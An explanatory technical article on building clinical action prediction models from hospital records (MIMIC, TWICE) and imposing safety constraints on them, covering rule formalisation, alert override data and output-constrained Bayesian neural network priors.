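# Safety constraints on clinical action predictions learned from patient records

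## How models learn clinical actions from patient records

Clinical action prediction uses a patient's recorded state to predict which treatment, order or other intervention a clinician gives or should give. For example, a model might estimate the chance that a doctor starts a blood-pressure drug within the hour, or predict the whole set of medicines a patient receives. Researchers train these models on past hospital records and hope to use them to warn or advise staff at the bedside. Ordinary training rewards a model for matching the records but does not prevent it from proposing an action that is contraindicated for the patient. Several families of methods try to prevent this with constraints, which are rules about the actions a given kind of patient may or may not receive.

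### What a hospital record holds

An electronic health record is a hospital's digital file on a patient. It combines nurses' charts, laboratory results, drug orders, infusions, procedures, free-text notes and the codes used to bill insurers. Much of the public research on intensive care uses records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the hospital's intensive care records from 2001 to 2012, which cover 38,597 adults, 49,785 hospital admissions and 53,423 stays in an intensive care unit (ICU). Each admission has on average 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements. Nurses verified the vital signs about once an hour.

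The successor database, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 2008 to 2022 and adds the emergency department, for a total of 364,627 people and 94,458 ICU stays. To protect privacy, the curators shift each patient's dates by a random offset. The intervals between a patient's events stay the same, so a model can still learn that a drug was given forty minutes after a fall in blood pressure. The shift hides the true year, but MIMIC-IV gives a three-year band for each patient, which lets researchers allow for changes in medical practice.

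MIMIC-IV keeps orders, prescriptions and administered doses in separate tables. A nurse may give an ordered drug late or never. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that the order-entry table holds the date and time of an order but little detail about it. They also call routine clinical data "sporadic and noisy", because staff collect them mainly to care for patients, not for research. The curators deliberately leave that noise in. Anyone building a training set has to choose which table counts as "the action taken", and two reasonable choices can label the same hour differently.

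### From a record to a row

Most models need the record as a table with one row per patient and moment. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method for building one. The researchers fix a prediction time for each patient, keep only the events before it, and take the label from what happens afterwards. Their labels are outcomes such as a long hospital stay. They sort diagnoses and drugs into 388 categories and count each twice, once over the past year and once over everything earlier, which gives 776 numbers per row. Models built on these counts performed best on more of the eight tasks than either a pretrained transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) or a pipeline of language models.

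When a model learns clinical actions, the label is a treatment. Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks*, built 405,000 rows from MIMIC-III, each with eight features of the patient's condition and a label for whether to treat low blood pressure. An earlier version, Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2019), in *Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks*, used nine features and handled the task as independent of time. Such a row describes a single moment, so a rising pressure of 58 looks the same as a falling one unless someone adds a feature for the trend.

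### One patient, one hour

During one hour in intensive care, a patient has a mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) of 58 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), which is hypotension, or low blood pressure. The patient's blood lactate is also raised. Lactate often builds up when tissues get too little oxygen, so clinicians use it to judge whether enough blood is reaching the organs, though it can rise for other reasons.

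The staff can wait, give fluids, start a vasopressor, or give fluids and a vasopressor together. The fluids are a salt solution run into a vein to increase blood volume. A vasopressor is a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The usual first choice is norepinephrine. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* explains that it also moves blood out of the veins and back towards the heart.

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is a common cause of these signs. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's (2026) international guidelines set a target mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg, according to ICU Management & Practice (2026). For older patients, the new edition lowers the target to between 60 and 65 mmHg, according to CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship*. A pressure of 58 is below both targets, so doing nothing is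 hard to defend.

Choosing among the other three options is harder. The review *Sepsis* gives the guideline figure of at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, and warns about overloading the patient. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* recommends a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low despite fluids, and an early start if the patient is severely unstable. The trials do not settle the timing. In the CENSER trial, early low-dose norepinephrine brought shock under control better within six hours. In CLOVERS, a strategy of less fluid and earlier vasopressors made no significant difference to deaths. Two competent doctors could therefore treat this patient differently, and the database would then hold different labels for nearly identical rows.

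### What clinicians did and what was best

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, trained a transformer with 79 million parameters to predict each next entry in the ICU records of 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. To forecast an event, the model generates 50 possible continuations of a patient's record, and the share that contain the event is the estimated probability. If 7 of the 50 include a vasopressor order within the hour, the estimate is 14%.

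They tested this at 1,000 moments when the mean arterial pressure had dropped below 65 in a patient who had received no vasopressor for a day. Given one moment when clinicians ordered a vasopressor within the hour and one when they did not, the model assigned the higher probability to the first about 93.5% of the time (this measure is the AUROC, and guessing scores 50%). Other models have learned from far more patients. The *Comet* models in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) trained on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients.

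All of this measures agreement with clinicians. At those 1,000 moments, clinicians ordered a vasopressor within the hour only 14% of the time. The other 86% all get the same label, although some may have been brief dips, some may have been cases where doctors tried fluids first, and some may have been oversights.

Lyu and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows the difference between what doctors do and what helps patients. They wrote a norepinephrine order into the record and let the model continue from there. The drug raises blood pressure, yet the model's predicted chance that the next reading would reach 65 fell by 1.4 percentage points. Doctors give norepinephrine to patients whose pressure is low and not recovering, so an order in the records is a sign of a sicker patient. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication.

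Potassium chloride adds potassium, yet in patients with a high potassium reading, an order for it raised the predicted chance of a lower reading within four hours by 1.3 points. Insulin, a correct treatment, raised that chance by 1.8 points. A plausible explanation is that doctors sometimes judge a high reading to be false because blood cells burst in the sample, and then treat the patient as they would have done anyway. The database does not record this judgement.

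Some of the field's terms overstate what models learn from patient records. For example, *EHR-R1* (2025), a language model for health records, is given a list of the events in a hospital stay and asked for the next provider-order "suggestion". But the records can only teach a model which order tended to come next, whether or not it was good advice.

### Probabilities and scores

A classifier normally assigns a probability to each option, or class. For the patient above, it might return 0.55 for no action, 0.25 for fluids, 0.08 for a vasopressor and 0.12 for both. The prediction is usually the class with the highest probability, which here is no action, even though the three treatment options have a combined probability of 0.45.

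Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the label. It flatters a model when one class is much more common than the rest, a condition known as class imbalance. With vasopressor orders at 14% of moments, a program that always predicts "no vasopressor" is 86% accurate and has no clinical use. The F1 score is a partial remedy. It counts the actions that the model predicted correctly (true positives, TP), the actions that it predicted wrongly (false positives, FP) and those it missed (false negatives, FN):

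F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The constant program has no true positives, so its F1 is zero.

Accuracy and F1 can differ widely on real data. On the test rows of the 2020 hypotension task, Yang and colleagues' baseline network, which had no built-in clinical rule, reached an accuracy of 0.738 and an F1 of 0.222. If F1 has its usual meaning there, with treatment as the positive class, these scores imply that the network correctly predicted treatment on about 4% of the rows and made errors on about 26%, or about seven errors for every correct prediction of treatment. On the training rows, the same calculation gives about 17% for correct predictions of treatment, so either treatment was rarer among the test rows or the network missed a much larger share of it there.

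### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Some methods for imposing clinical rules use Bayesian inference, which can be illustrated with a coin. Suppose a coin is either fair or loaded to land heads 80% of the time, and before any toss you think it is 90% likely to be fair. That starting belief is the prior. You then toss the coin ten times and get eight heads and two tails. The likelihood is the probability of that exact sequence under each hypothesis, which is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, for the fair coin and 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067, for the loaded one. Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood gives 0.00088 for the fair coin and 0.00067 for the loaded one. Rescaling these to add up to one gives the posterior, the belief after seeing the data, which is 57% for the fair coin and 43% for the loaded one.

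With no tosses, the posterior equals the prior. After eighty heads in a hundred tosses, the probability that the coin is fair drops below one in ten million, and the initial 90% belief that it was fair hardly matters. A Bayesian neural network applies the same rule to its weights, which are its adjustable numbers. Patient records replace the tosses, and initial beliefs about which weights are plausible replace the 90%.

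Balancing the training data, a common fix for class imbalance, can distort the predicted probabilities. Yang and colleagues used a balanced dataset in their 2019 experiment. A model trained on equal numbers of treated and untreated rows starts, in effect, from even odds. Suppose it gives treatment a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, on a ward where staff treat 14% of such patients. Replacing the even starting odds with 14 to 86 lowers the probability to about 0.39 and changes the predicted class from treatment to no treatment.

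### Failing a small group

Even F1 averages over all rows, so it can completely hide how a model performs on a small group. For example, in a set of 100,000 patient-hours, 1,000 might resemble the hour described above, with very low blood pressure, raised lactate, and real danger if nobody acts. Treatment is the right label for all of those and for 13,000 of the others. Model A predicts no action for every dangerous hour and makes 4,000 errors elsewhere, half of them missed treatments and half false alarms. Model B makes the same 4,000 errors but gets every dangerous hour right.

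| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 1,000 dangerous hours | 1,000 | 0 |
| Errors in the other 99,000 hours | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 96% |
| F1 for treatment | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Model A is wrong for every patient in the group and still has an accuracy of 95%. The two models' accuracy differs by one point, and a different random split of the data could produce a difference that large when the test set is small. A test set of 500 hours would contain about five dangerous hours.

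Scoring the group separately reveals Model A's errors only if the group's labels are correct. If staff had overlooked those 1,000 hours and the records showed no treatment for any of them, Model A's predictions would match every label in the group, and its overall accuracy would rise to 96%. Model B's accuracy would fall to 95% because it proposes treatment each time.

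## What makes a clinical action forbidden

When the recorded label for a dangerous hour is wrong, comparing a model's prediction with that label cannot reveal the model's error. Clinical rules provide a second standard because experts can write them without relying on what staff did for any particular patient. But guidelines are usually worded too loosely for a program to check, so the rules must first be stated precisely.

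### A region, a set and a relation

In 2020, Yang and colleagues defined a constraint on a model's output as a triple (C_x, C_y, ∘). C_x is the constrained region, a set of inputs, which in this setting are patient states. C_y assigns a set of outputs to each state x in that region. The symbol ∘ stands for either "in" (∈) or "not in" (∉). The model's outputs satisfy the constraint if

y ∘ C_y(x) for every x in C_x,

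where y is the output for state x. A constraint with ∈ is positive and lists the outputs the model must choose from. A constraint with ∉ is negative and lists those it must avoid. Outside C_x, the constraint has no bearing on the output.

One of their rules for low blood pressure covers patients with high creatinine, high blood urea nitrogen and low urine output, which together suggest failing kidneys. For these patients C_y(x) contains only "treat", and the relation is ∈. A second rule requires treatment when lactate is high and bicarbonate is low. In their 2019 experiment, Yang and colleagues used a simpler rule that any patient with a mean arterial pressure below 65 should receive some action.

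In those examples C_y(x) is the same for everyone in the region, but it can also vary with x. For example, the sepsis guideline sets a minimum of 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, so the smallest permitted volume is 2,100 millilitres for a 70-kilogram patient and 1,500 for a 50-kilogram patient.

When the possible actions form a short list, every positive constraint has an equivalent negative one. If Y is the full list and A is the permitted part, then

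y ∈ A exactly when y ∉ Y \ A,

where Y \ A means everything in Y that is outside A. With the four options of no action, fluids, a vasopressor or both, "choose one of the last three" and "do not choose no action" are the same rule. As the 2019 paper notes, the two kinds of constraint are complements in discrete space.

The two rules are equivalent only while the list of options stays fixed. If the hospital adds a fifth option, such as reducing a sedative that is lowering the patient's blood pressure, the negative rule permits the new option, but the positive rule excludes it until someone updates that rule.

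Rules about drug combinations nearly always state what is forbidden, because there are too many permitted combinations to list. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses 131 drug classes, which can form 2¹³¹ combinations. A rule against one pair of classes forbids a quarter of these and leaves about 2 × 10³⁹.

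### How much violation a constraint allows

The definition also has to cover a model that puts some probability on a forbidden action. Yang and colleagues' 2020 paper handles this with a tolerance, ε (epsilon), between 0 and 1. For a list of discrete actions, a model ε-satisfies a constraint if, for every x in C_x,

(total probability of the permitted actions at x) ≥ 1 − ε.

They state this condition for a Bayesian neural network's predictions before training, and the same check applies to the trained network. The constraint is hard when ε = 0 and soft otherwise. In their method, ε is a goal that researchers check afterwards on test data rather than set in advance. A constraint can also specify a probability distribution over the outputs instead of a permitted set, in which case ε limits how far the model's distribution may differ from the specified one.

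For the patient in the previous section, the model assigned a probability of 0.55 to taking no action and a combined 0.45 to the three treatments. Under the rule that a pressure below 65 requires treatment, the model satisfies the constraint only if ε is at least 0.55.

This measure can differ sharply from the violation rate, which counts predicted classes. If a model can predict only "treat" or "no action", and it gives "no action" a probability of 0.49 for every patient in the region, it always predicts treatment. Its violation rate is zero, but the smallest ε it satisfies is 0.49. Another model might give "no action" a probability near zero for 9,999 patients in the region and 0.99 for the last one. Its violation rate is 0.01%, but its ε is 0.99, because the highest probability for any patient in the region determines ε.

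A hard constraint requires a forbidden action to have a probability of exactly zero. An ordinary neural network classifier cannot strictly meet this requirement because its final step, the softmax function, gives every class a probability above zero. It needs a further step, such as an output filter that removes the forbidden action.

### One drug, two drugs, a sequence

The simplest rules concern one action in one kind of patient, such as a contraindication, which is a condition that makes a particular drug unsafe. Other rules concern pairs of drugs that are each acceptable alone. Jiang and colleagues use both kinds in one system. Its recommendations must not include any drug that triggers a contraindication rule (a hard constraint), but they can include drugs that interact as long as the severity-weighted interaction score stays below a ceiling (a soft constraint).

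How a pair rule fits the formal definition depends on whether the two drugs are ordered together. If they are, the output y is a set of drugs, and every set containing both is forbidden. If the patient already takes one of them, that drug is part of the patient state x, and the rule forbids the single action of adding the second.

Rules about the order of treatments require even more history in x. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2026 guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose keeps rising, and adding epinephrine if blood pressure stays too low despite both drugs. A table row with only the current blood pressure and lactate doesn't show which step a patient has reached.

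Deadlines are even harder to express as constraints. The same guidelines recommend giving antimicrobials ideally within one hour of recognising septic shock. A prediction of "no antibiotic yet" is acceptable twenty minutes after recognition but breaks the rule at sixty minutes, when a warning comes too late to help. A constraint that checks each moment separately must therefore either start early and forbid some acceptable waiting, or start late and miss the deadline.

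### Where rules come from

Clinical guidelines are the most authoritative source of constraints, but few of their statements are absolute. The 2026 sepsis guidelines contain 129 statements. For most of them, the panel either "recommends" an action or only "suggests" it, and grades the certainty of the evidence separately. The panel recommends the one-hour antimicrobial target on evidence of very low certainty. It recommends against starches as a resuscitation fluid on evidence of high certainty, which is about the closest the guidelines come to a ban. It only suggests giving fluids before vasopressors, on evidence of very low certainty. Coding all three as hard constraints discards these differences in strength and certainty.

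Guidelines also change. The 2026 edition has 46 new statements and sets a lower pressure target for patients aged 65 and over. The rule from the 2019 experiment would require treatment for a 70-year-old with a pressure of 62 mmHg, who is already within that target. Even for younger patients, the panel notes that staff cannot hold the pressure at exactly 65 mmHg and considers a range of about 5 mmHg either way reasonable.

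Drug labels list contraindications and dose limits for a drug's approved uses. Doctors also prescribe drugs for other uses, for which the label may give no guidance or may give a warning that matters less when the illness is serious. *MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models in online consultations, combines guidelines and labels with statistics on real prescriptions, and clinicians then reviewed the result.

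Statistics on past practice are a risky source of prohibitions because an unusual action may be correct. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients to flag decisions that were improbable given the care of earlier patients with similar conditions. A panel of 15 critical care experts assessed 222 of the alerts. Between 25% and 66% were useful, and although the share was highest for the most unusual decisions, about a third of those alerts were still false alarms.

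Interaction databases such as DrugBank cover far more drug pairs than any panel could discuss, and researchers also use them to measure the safety of predicted drug sets. Their entries describe drugs in general and leave out most of the individual patient's situation. According to *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, most alerts in one customised hospital system were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient.

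Doctors have lists of drugs to reconsider for older adults. The American Geriatrics Society's Beers Criteria cover potentially inappropriate prescribing from age 65. The STOPP list has a similar purpose, and its companion, START, lists treatments that doctors may have wrongly left out, such as an anticoagulant for some patients with an irregular heartbeat. This makes START entries closer to positive constraints. Jiang and colleagues used these lists as a separate check on their system because they had already used the interaction database as its filter. Because "potentially inappropriate" means only that a doctor should reconsider the drug, a program that treats every such entry as a ban will forbid some sound prescriptions.

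Local experts can adapt rules to their own hospital, but Hauskrecht and colleagues describe this work as tedious and its coverage of complex events as limited. They also note that hospitals often switch off rules that cause too many false alarms. A sensible rule may also use the wrong field in the patient record. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that was meant to help nurses identify patients with suicidal thoughts, but responded to diagnoses such as depression on the patient's long-term problem list instead of the reason for the current admission. Yang and colleagues (2020) also warn that an expert could specify a constraint wrongly or even maliciously, and propose making constraints public so that others can review them.

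### Four hard cases

A patient near the end of life has a mean arterial pressure of 52 and is receiving comfort care, which aims to relieve symptoms rather than prolong life. The rule for a pressure below 65 requires fluids or a vasopressor, but either could be an unwanted intrusion for this patient, and the right choice is to leave the pressure untreated. The sepsis guidelines recommend that clinicians discuss the goals of care with patients or families, and suggest doing so within 72 hours. They report insufficient evidence for any standard criterion for identifying who needs that conversation, so a program cannot infer the goal from the vital signs and has to find the decision in the record. Past records also contain such patients, whose untreated low pressures look the same as oversights unless the data include the decision to withdraw treatment.

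The second case is a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. A rule against giving penicillin to an allergic patient is sound, but the record is often wrong. *Direct oral amoxicillin challenge in a tertiary care center* (Harris, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10% of hospital patients have a penicillin allergy on file and that more than 90% of those entries are mistaken. Some patients had a viral rash or a side effect such as nausea, some have an allergic relative, and real allergies can fade with time.

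*Amoxicillin Direct Oral Challenge in Hospitalized Patients With High-Risk Allergic Reactions* (Le, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) covers 169 patients whose recorded reactions sounded serious, including hives, swelling and anaphylaxis. Under supervision, each took a small dose of amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and then a larger one. Of these patients, 159 (94.1%) had no worrying symptoms and had the allergy removed from their records. The other ten had mild reactions, and none needed epinephrine. All the original reactions were at least ten years old, so the result does not show that penicillin is safe for someone whose reaction was more recent.

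Le and colleagues list the harms of obeying a mistaken allergy entry as more infections with resistant bacteria, longer hospital stays and a greater chance that the antibiotic fails. Many patients have already shown that their entry is wrong. In *Point prevalence survey of antibiotic allergies in hospitalized patients*, 40% of patients with a penicillin allergy on file had received penicillin since the original reaction, some of them by accident.

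In the third case, a doctor deliberately prescribes two drugs that interact. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens its effect, which can cause bleeding. If a patient needs both, the doctor can check the patient's clotting often and adjust the warfarin dose. An older trial at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that nearly blocked the combination. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had not received one of the two drugs when they needed it, though none were harmed.

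The formal definition can cover this case if the model's output includes monitoring. Then {warfarin, antibiotic} stays forbidden, but {warfarin, antibiotic, clotting tests} is permitted. A model that predicts only drugs cannot make this distinction.

The fourth case is a rule that lowers the dose of a drug when the kidneys work poorly. Doctors estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine in the blood, and this patient has had no blood test. Compare two ways of writing the rule:

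- Block the full dose if estimated clearance is below 30.
- Allow the full dose only if estimated clearance is 30 or more.

The two versions have the same effect for every patient with a test result. With no result, neither comparison is true, so the first version allows the full dose and the second blocks it. A commenter made the same point about date filters in HL7's *I would avoid this comparison "null is not equivalent to false"*, a request to correct the guide to a language for clinical rules. HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Specification* gives that language three truth values: true, false and null, where null means unknown. This lets a rule's author choose what happens when a value is unknown.

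The reason a value is missing also matters. *The Problem of 'Boolean' or two-valued data*, from the health-record standards project openEHR, lists separate codes for values that are unknown, hidden for privacy or not applicable. Someone with the right access can look up a hidden result, but if nobody ran the test, the patient needs to give a new blood sample. Many training sets lose this information because researchers fill each gap with an average value. The kidney rule would then treat an untested patient as if their result were average.

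### How often clinicians override alerts

These cases matter because they are common. Hospital ordering systems apply thousands of coded rules and show an alert when a prescriber breaks one, but the prescriber can usually override it. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and found that doctors overrode 90% of interaction alerts. A later review, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), put the rate at 79.8%, with individual studies between 55.4% and 95.7%. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons for overriding an alert.

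Whether those overrides were right is much less certain. Across the studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020) examined over 16,000 interaction alerts in a newly implemented commercial ordering system. Prescribers overrode nearly 96% of them, and chart reviewers judged 45.4% of the overrides appropriate. Prescribers overrode 87% of the high-priority alerts, but reviewers judged only 0.5% of those overrides appropriate. The researchers found 5.1 adverse drug events per 100 overrides. Nearly half of the overrides in the full set therefore suggest that the rules were too broad, while the high-priority overrides seem to be mostly prescribers' mistakes.

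An overridden allergy alert may be only weak evidence that the order was unsafe. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) studied 101,492 alerts from one hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The ordered drug exactly matched the recorded allergen in only 9.7% of cases. The rest concerned a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy. In 70% of cases the patient had received the ordered drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy.

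Those figures suggest that many of the alerts were unnecessary. But prescribers also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same rate as for milder ones. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect alerts to be false alarms and pick a meaningless reason to dismiss them. An override rate near 99% is therefore good evidence that the rules apply to too many patients, but it can't reliably show whether a particular order was safe.

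*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialist hospital whose system reviewed orders at three levels of strictness. Staff stopped 96.9% of orders that broke mandatory rules, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. The levels also covered different kinds of problem, so strictness may not explain the whole gap. The paper recommends reserving the mandatory level for contraindications.

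### The parts of a usable rule

Each hard case shows what the short version of a rule leaves out. The comfort care case requires an exception that removes some patients from the constrained region. Because an allergy can be recorded by mistake, the allergy rule's condition must include later evidence as well as the original entry. The permitted set for the interacting pair must include monitoring, and the kidney rule needs an instruction for missing data. The table fills in these parts as an illustration, but a hospital's own experts would have to settle the details.

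| Rule | Condition | Permitted set | Exceptions | If data are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure in sepsis | Mean pressure below 65, or below 60 from age 65 | Fluids, vasopressor or both | Comfort care; treatment refused | No recent reading: measure again before predicting |
| Penicillin allergy | Recorded reaction to a penicillin | Suitable antibiotics of other types | Penicillin tolerated since the reaction | No date or description: ask the patient, and avoid penicillin until then |
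| Warfarin and interacting antibiotic | Patient takes warfarin | Another antibiotic, or this one with clotting tests | Bleeding or unstable clotting: no combination, even with tests | Drug list unverified: check for warfarin |
| Drug cleared by the kidneys | Clearance below the drug's limit | Lower dose or another drug | Urgent first dose | No creatinine result: order the test, without delaying an urgent first dose |

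A program can apply a rule like this only if the patient state includes the facts that the rule mentions. The nine features in Yang and colleagues' 2019 experiment described the patient's physiology, such as blood pressure and lactate. The constraint could not make an exception for comfort care using those features, so it required treatment for dying patients as well.

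## Class-level priors in a Bayesian neural network

To make a rule that a program can check influence the model's predictions, Yang and colleagues build it into the prior of a Bayesian neural network. They call the result an output-constrained Bayesian neural network, or OC-BNN. The prior is the starting belief about which weights are plausible, and training on patient records updates it. In an OC-BNN, a class-level prior specifies how probable each class of action should be for patients in the constrained region.

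### Why a prior over weights cannot state a rule

In their 2019 experiment, Yang and colleagues passed nine patient features through two hidden layers of 200 nodes each. A node adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the total through a fixed curve. With two outputs, such a network has about 42,600 weights. The usual prior draws every one of them independently from the same normal distribution:

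p(W) = ∏ N(W_j; 0, σ²),

where W stands for all the weights together and σ sets their typical size. Nothing in this formula mentions blood pressure or treatment.

In a simpler model, such as logistic regression, each feature has a single weight. An expert who believes that high lactate makes treatment more likely can express this as a prior that favours a positive weight for lactate. In the network, lactate has 200 weights in the first layer, and their effect depends on the 40,000 weights between the hidden layers. Swapping two nodes in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the predictions. No individual weight therefore has a fixed clinical meaning that an expert could use to constrain it.

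A rule also applies only to some patients, while the weights help determine the predictions for all of them. Raising a few weights to make the network predict more treatment at high lactate will usually change its predictions at normal lactate too.

Researchers outside medicine have run into the same problem. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) notes that it is unclear which functions a prior over weights implies, and that some networks with such priors are very sensitive to their settings. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by applying Bayesian inference to the network's predictions instead of its weights. The OC-BNN keeps the distribution over weights but scores each set of weights by the predictions it produces.

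### From a rule to a prior

The construction has four steps:

1. Sample n patient states, x₁ to xₙ, from the constrained region.
2. Run the network with weights W on each state to get its class probabilities, Φ_W(x).
3. Score those probabilities with a Dirichlet density, which is high when the permitted classes have most of the probability.
4. Multiply all the scores into the ordinary weight prior.

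The resulting prior is

p_C(W) ∝ p(W) × Dir(Φ_W(x₁); α) × … × Dir(Φ_W(xₙ); α).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Weights that break the rule at the sampled states get a low score, so they are improbable before training begins.

For the rule about high lactate and low bicarbonate, the sampled states might have lactate above 2.2 millimoles per litre and bicarbonate below 22. Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024) used these cut-offs in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors* when they repeated the hypotension task on MIMIC-IV. The sampler also has to supply values for the six features the rule doesn't mention (mean arterial pressure, age, weight, urine output, creatinine and blood urea nitrogen), because the network takes them as inputs too.

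A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. For K classes with probabilities p₁ to p_K, its density is

Dir(p; α) = p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1) / B(α),

where B(α) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to one. Each class has its own parameter α. A class with a larger α should receive more of the probability, and larger values overall make the density more sharply peaked.

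### The numbers for low blood pressure

The hypotension task has two classes, "action" and "no action". Yang and colleagues' 2020 experiment gives "no action" a parameter of 2 and "action" a parameter of 40. If a is the network's probability of action at a sampled state, the score is

1,640 × a³⁹ × (1 − a).

It peaks where a = 39/40, or 0.975. These are the scores at several probabilities:

| Probability of action | Score |
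|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.6 |
| 0.975 | 15.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1 | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁶ |

Suppose two settings of the weights are equally plausible under the ordinary prior, and their predictions differ at only one sampled state. The first assigns a probability of 0.9 to action there, and the second assigns 0.5. The constrained prior makes the first setting about 1.8 billion times as probable as the second. If the second assigned 0.1 instead of 0.5, its prior probability would fall by a further factor of about 10²⁷.

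The score also falls as the probability of action approaches one, and is zero at exactly one. A network that gives treatment a probability of 99.9% scores lower than one that gives it 90%. The score peaks when 2.5% of the probability is left on the forbidden action, so a network that matched the peak for every patient in the region would satisfy the constraint only if the tolerance ε from the formal definition were 0.025 or more.

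Each treated patient in this state in the records would multiply the likelihood by a, and each untreated patient would multiply it by 1 − a. The score a³⁹ × (1 − a) therefore has the same effect, up to a constant, as 39 imaginary "action" labels and one imaginary "no action" label, which statisticians call pseudo-observations. Adding 38 real "no action" labels for the same state would bring the total to 39 labels of each kind and lower the peak to 0.5.

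An engineer could therefore get exactly the same posterior from an ordinary Bayesian network by adding 40 invented rows to the training data for each sampled state. A reviewer of Yang and colleagues' 2020 paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, made a similar point, describing the key idea as simply "some soft data likelihood". Keeping the rule in the prior is still useful because the records stay unchanged, and anyone can read the rule, change its strength or remove it without searching a database for invented patients.

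The number of sampled states is easy to overlook, but it controls the strength of the rule even when the wording stays the same. Fifty sampled states amount to 1,950 "action" and 50 "no action" pseudo-observations, and a hundred states amount to twice as many of each.

The 2019 experiment used different parameters, 10 for the permitted class and 0.01 for the forbidden one. Subtracting one from each gives 9 labels for action and −0.99 labels for no action. These can't be read as pseudo-observations, because a number of patients can't be negative. The score keeps rising with the probability of action, and grows without limit as that probability approaches one. For networks that are far from obeying the rule, it is weaker than the score with the 2020 parameters, favouring a probability of 0.9 over 0.5 by a factor of about 1,000 rather than 1.8 billion.

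### When several treatments are permitted

The Dirichlet score needs more care when a rule permits several actions. For the earlier patient with a mean arterial pressure of 58, the options are no action, fluids, a vasopressor or both, and the rule requires one of the three treatments. If "no action" has a parameter of 2 and each treatment has a parameter of 40, the score peaks when each treatment has a probability of about 0.33. The score then heavily penalises a network that strongly favours fluids, even though the rule permits fluids.

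A simple remedy is to add the probabilities of the three treatments and score only the total, using the same two-class formula. Another is to give each permitted class a parameter of 1, which makes its exponent zero, and the forbidden class a parameter below 1. The general formula in the 2019 paper has this form. This second remedy penalises probability on the forbidden class and lets the choice among the treatments be learned from the records, but it also brings back the unlimited reward for certainty.

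When the output is a number, such as a dose, a prior can penalise forbidden ranges directly. For this case, Yang and colleagues multiply the weight prior by

exp(−γ × average violation over the sampled states),

where the violation is large if a prediction falls well inside the forbidden range and near zero if it falls outside. Because this formula uses an average, sampling more states makes the check more thorough without making the rule stronger. The strength depends on γ, which they set to 10,000 in a test on human arm movements.

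That test also shows that enforcing a constraint can make predictions less accurate. The network predicted shoulder angles a fraction of a second ahead, and the constraint ruled out angles beyond the range seen in the recorded motions. With 50 sampled states, the share of probability on impossible positions fell from 18.4% to less than 0.001% on the test data, but the typical prediction error rose by about two-thirds. The paper describes predictive performance as similar, which is hard to reconcile with that increase.

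### Finding weights that fit the rule and the records

Training combines the constrained prior with the records, D, to give the posterior:

p(W | D, C) ∝ p_C(W) × p(D | W).

Calculating exact probabilities would require adding up the right-hand side over every possible setting of some 42,600 weights, which is infeasible. Practical methods approximate the posterior with a collection of networks or with a simpler distribution. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints*, object that the constant needed to make the constrained prior add up to one is often hard to calculate and may not exist. Many methods never use this constant, because they use only how the formula changes when the weights change. With parameters of 2 and 40, the constant exists because no score can exceed 15.3.

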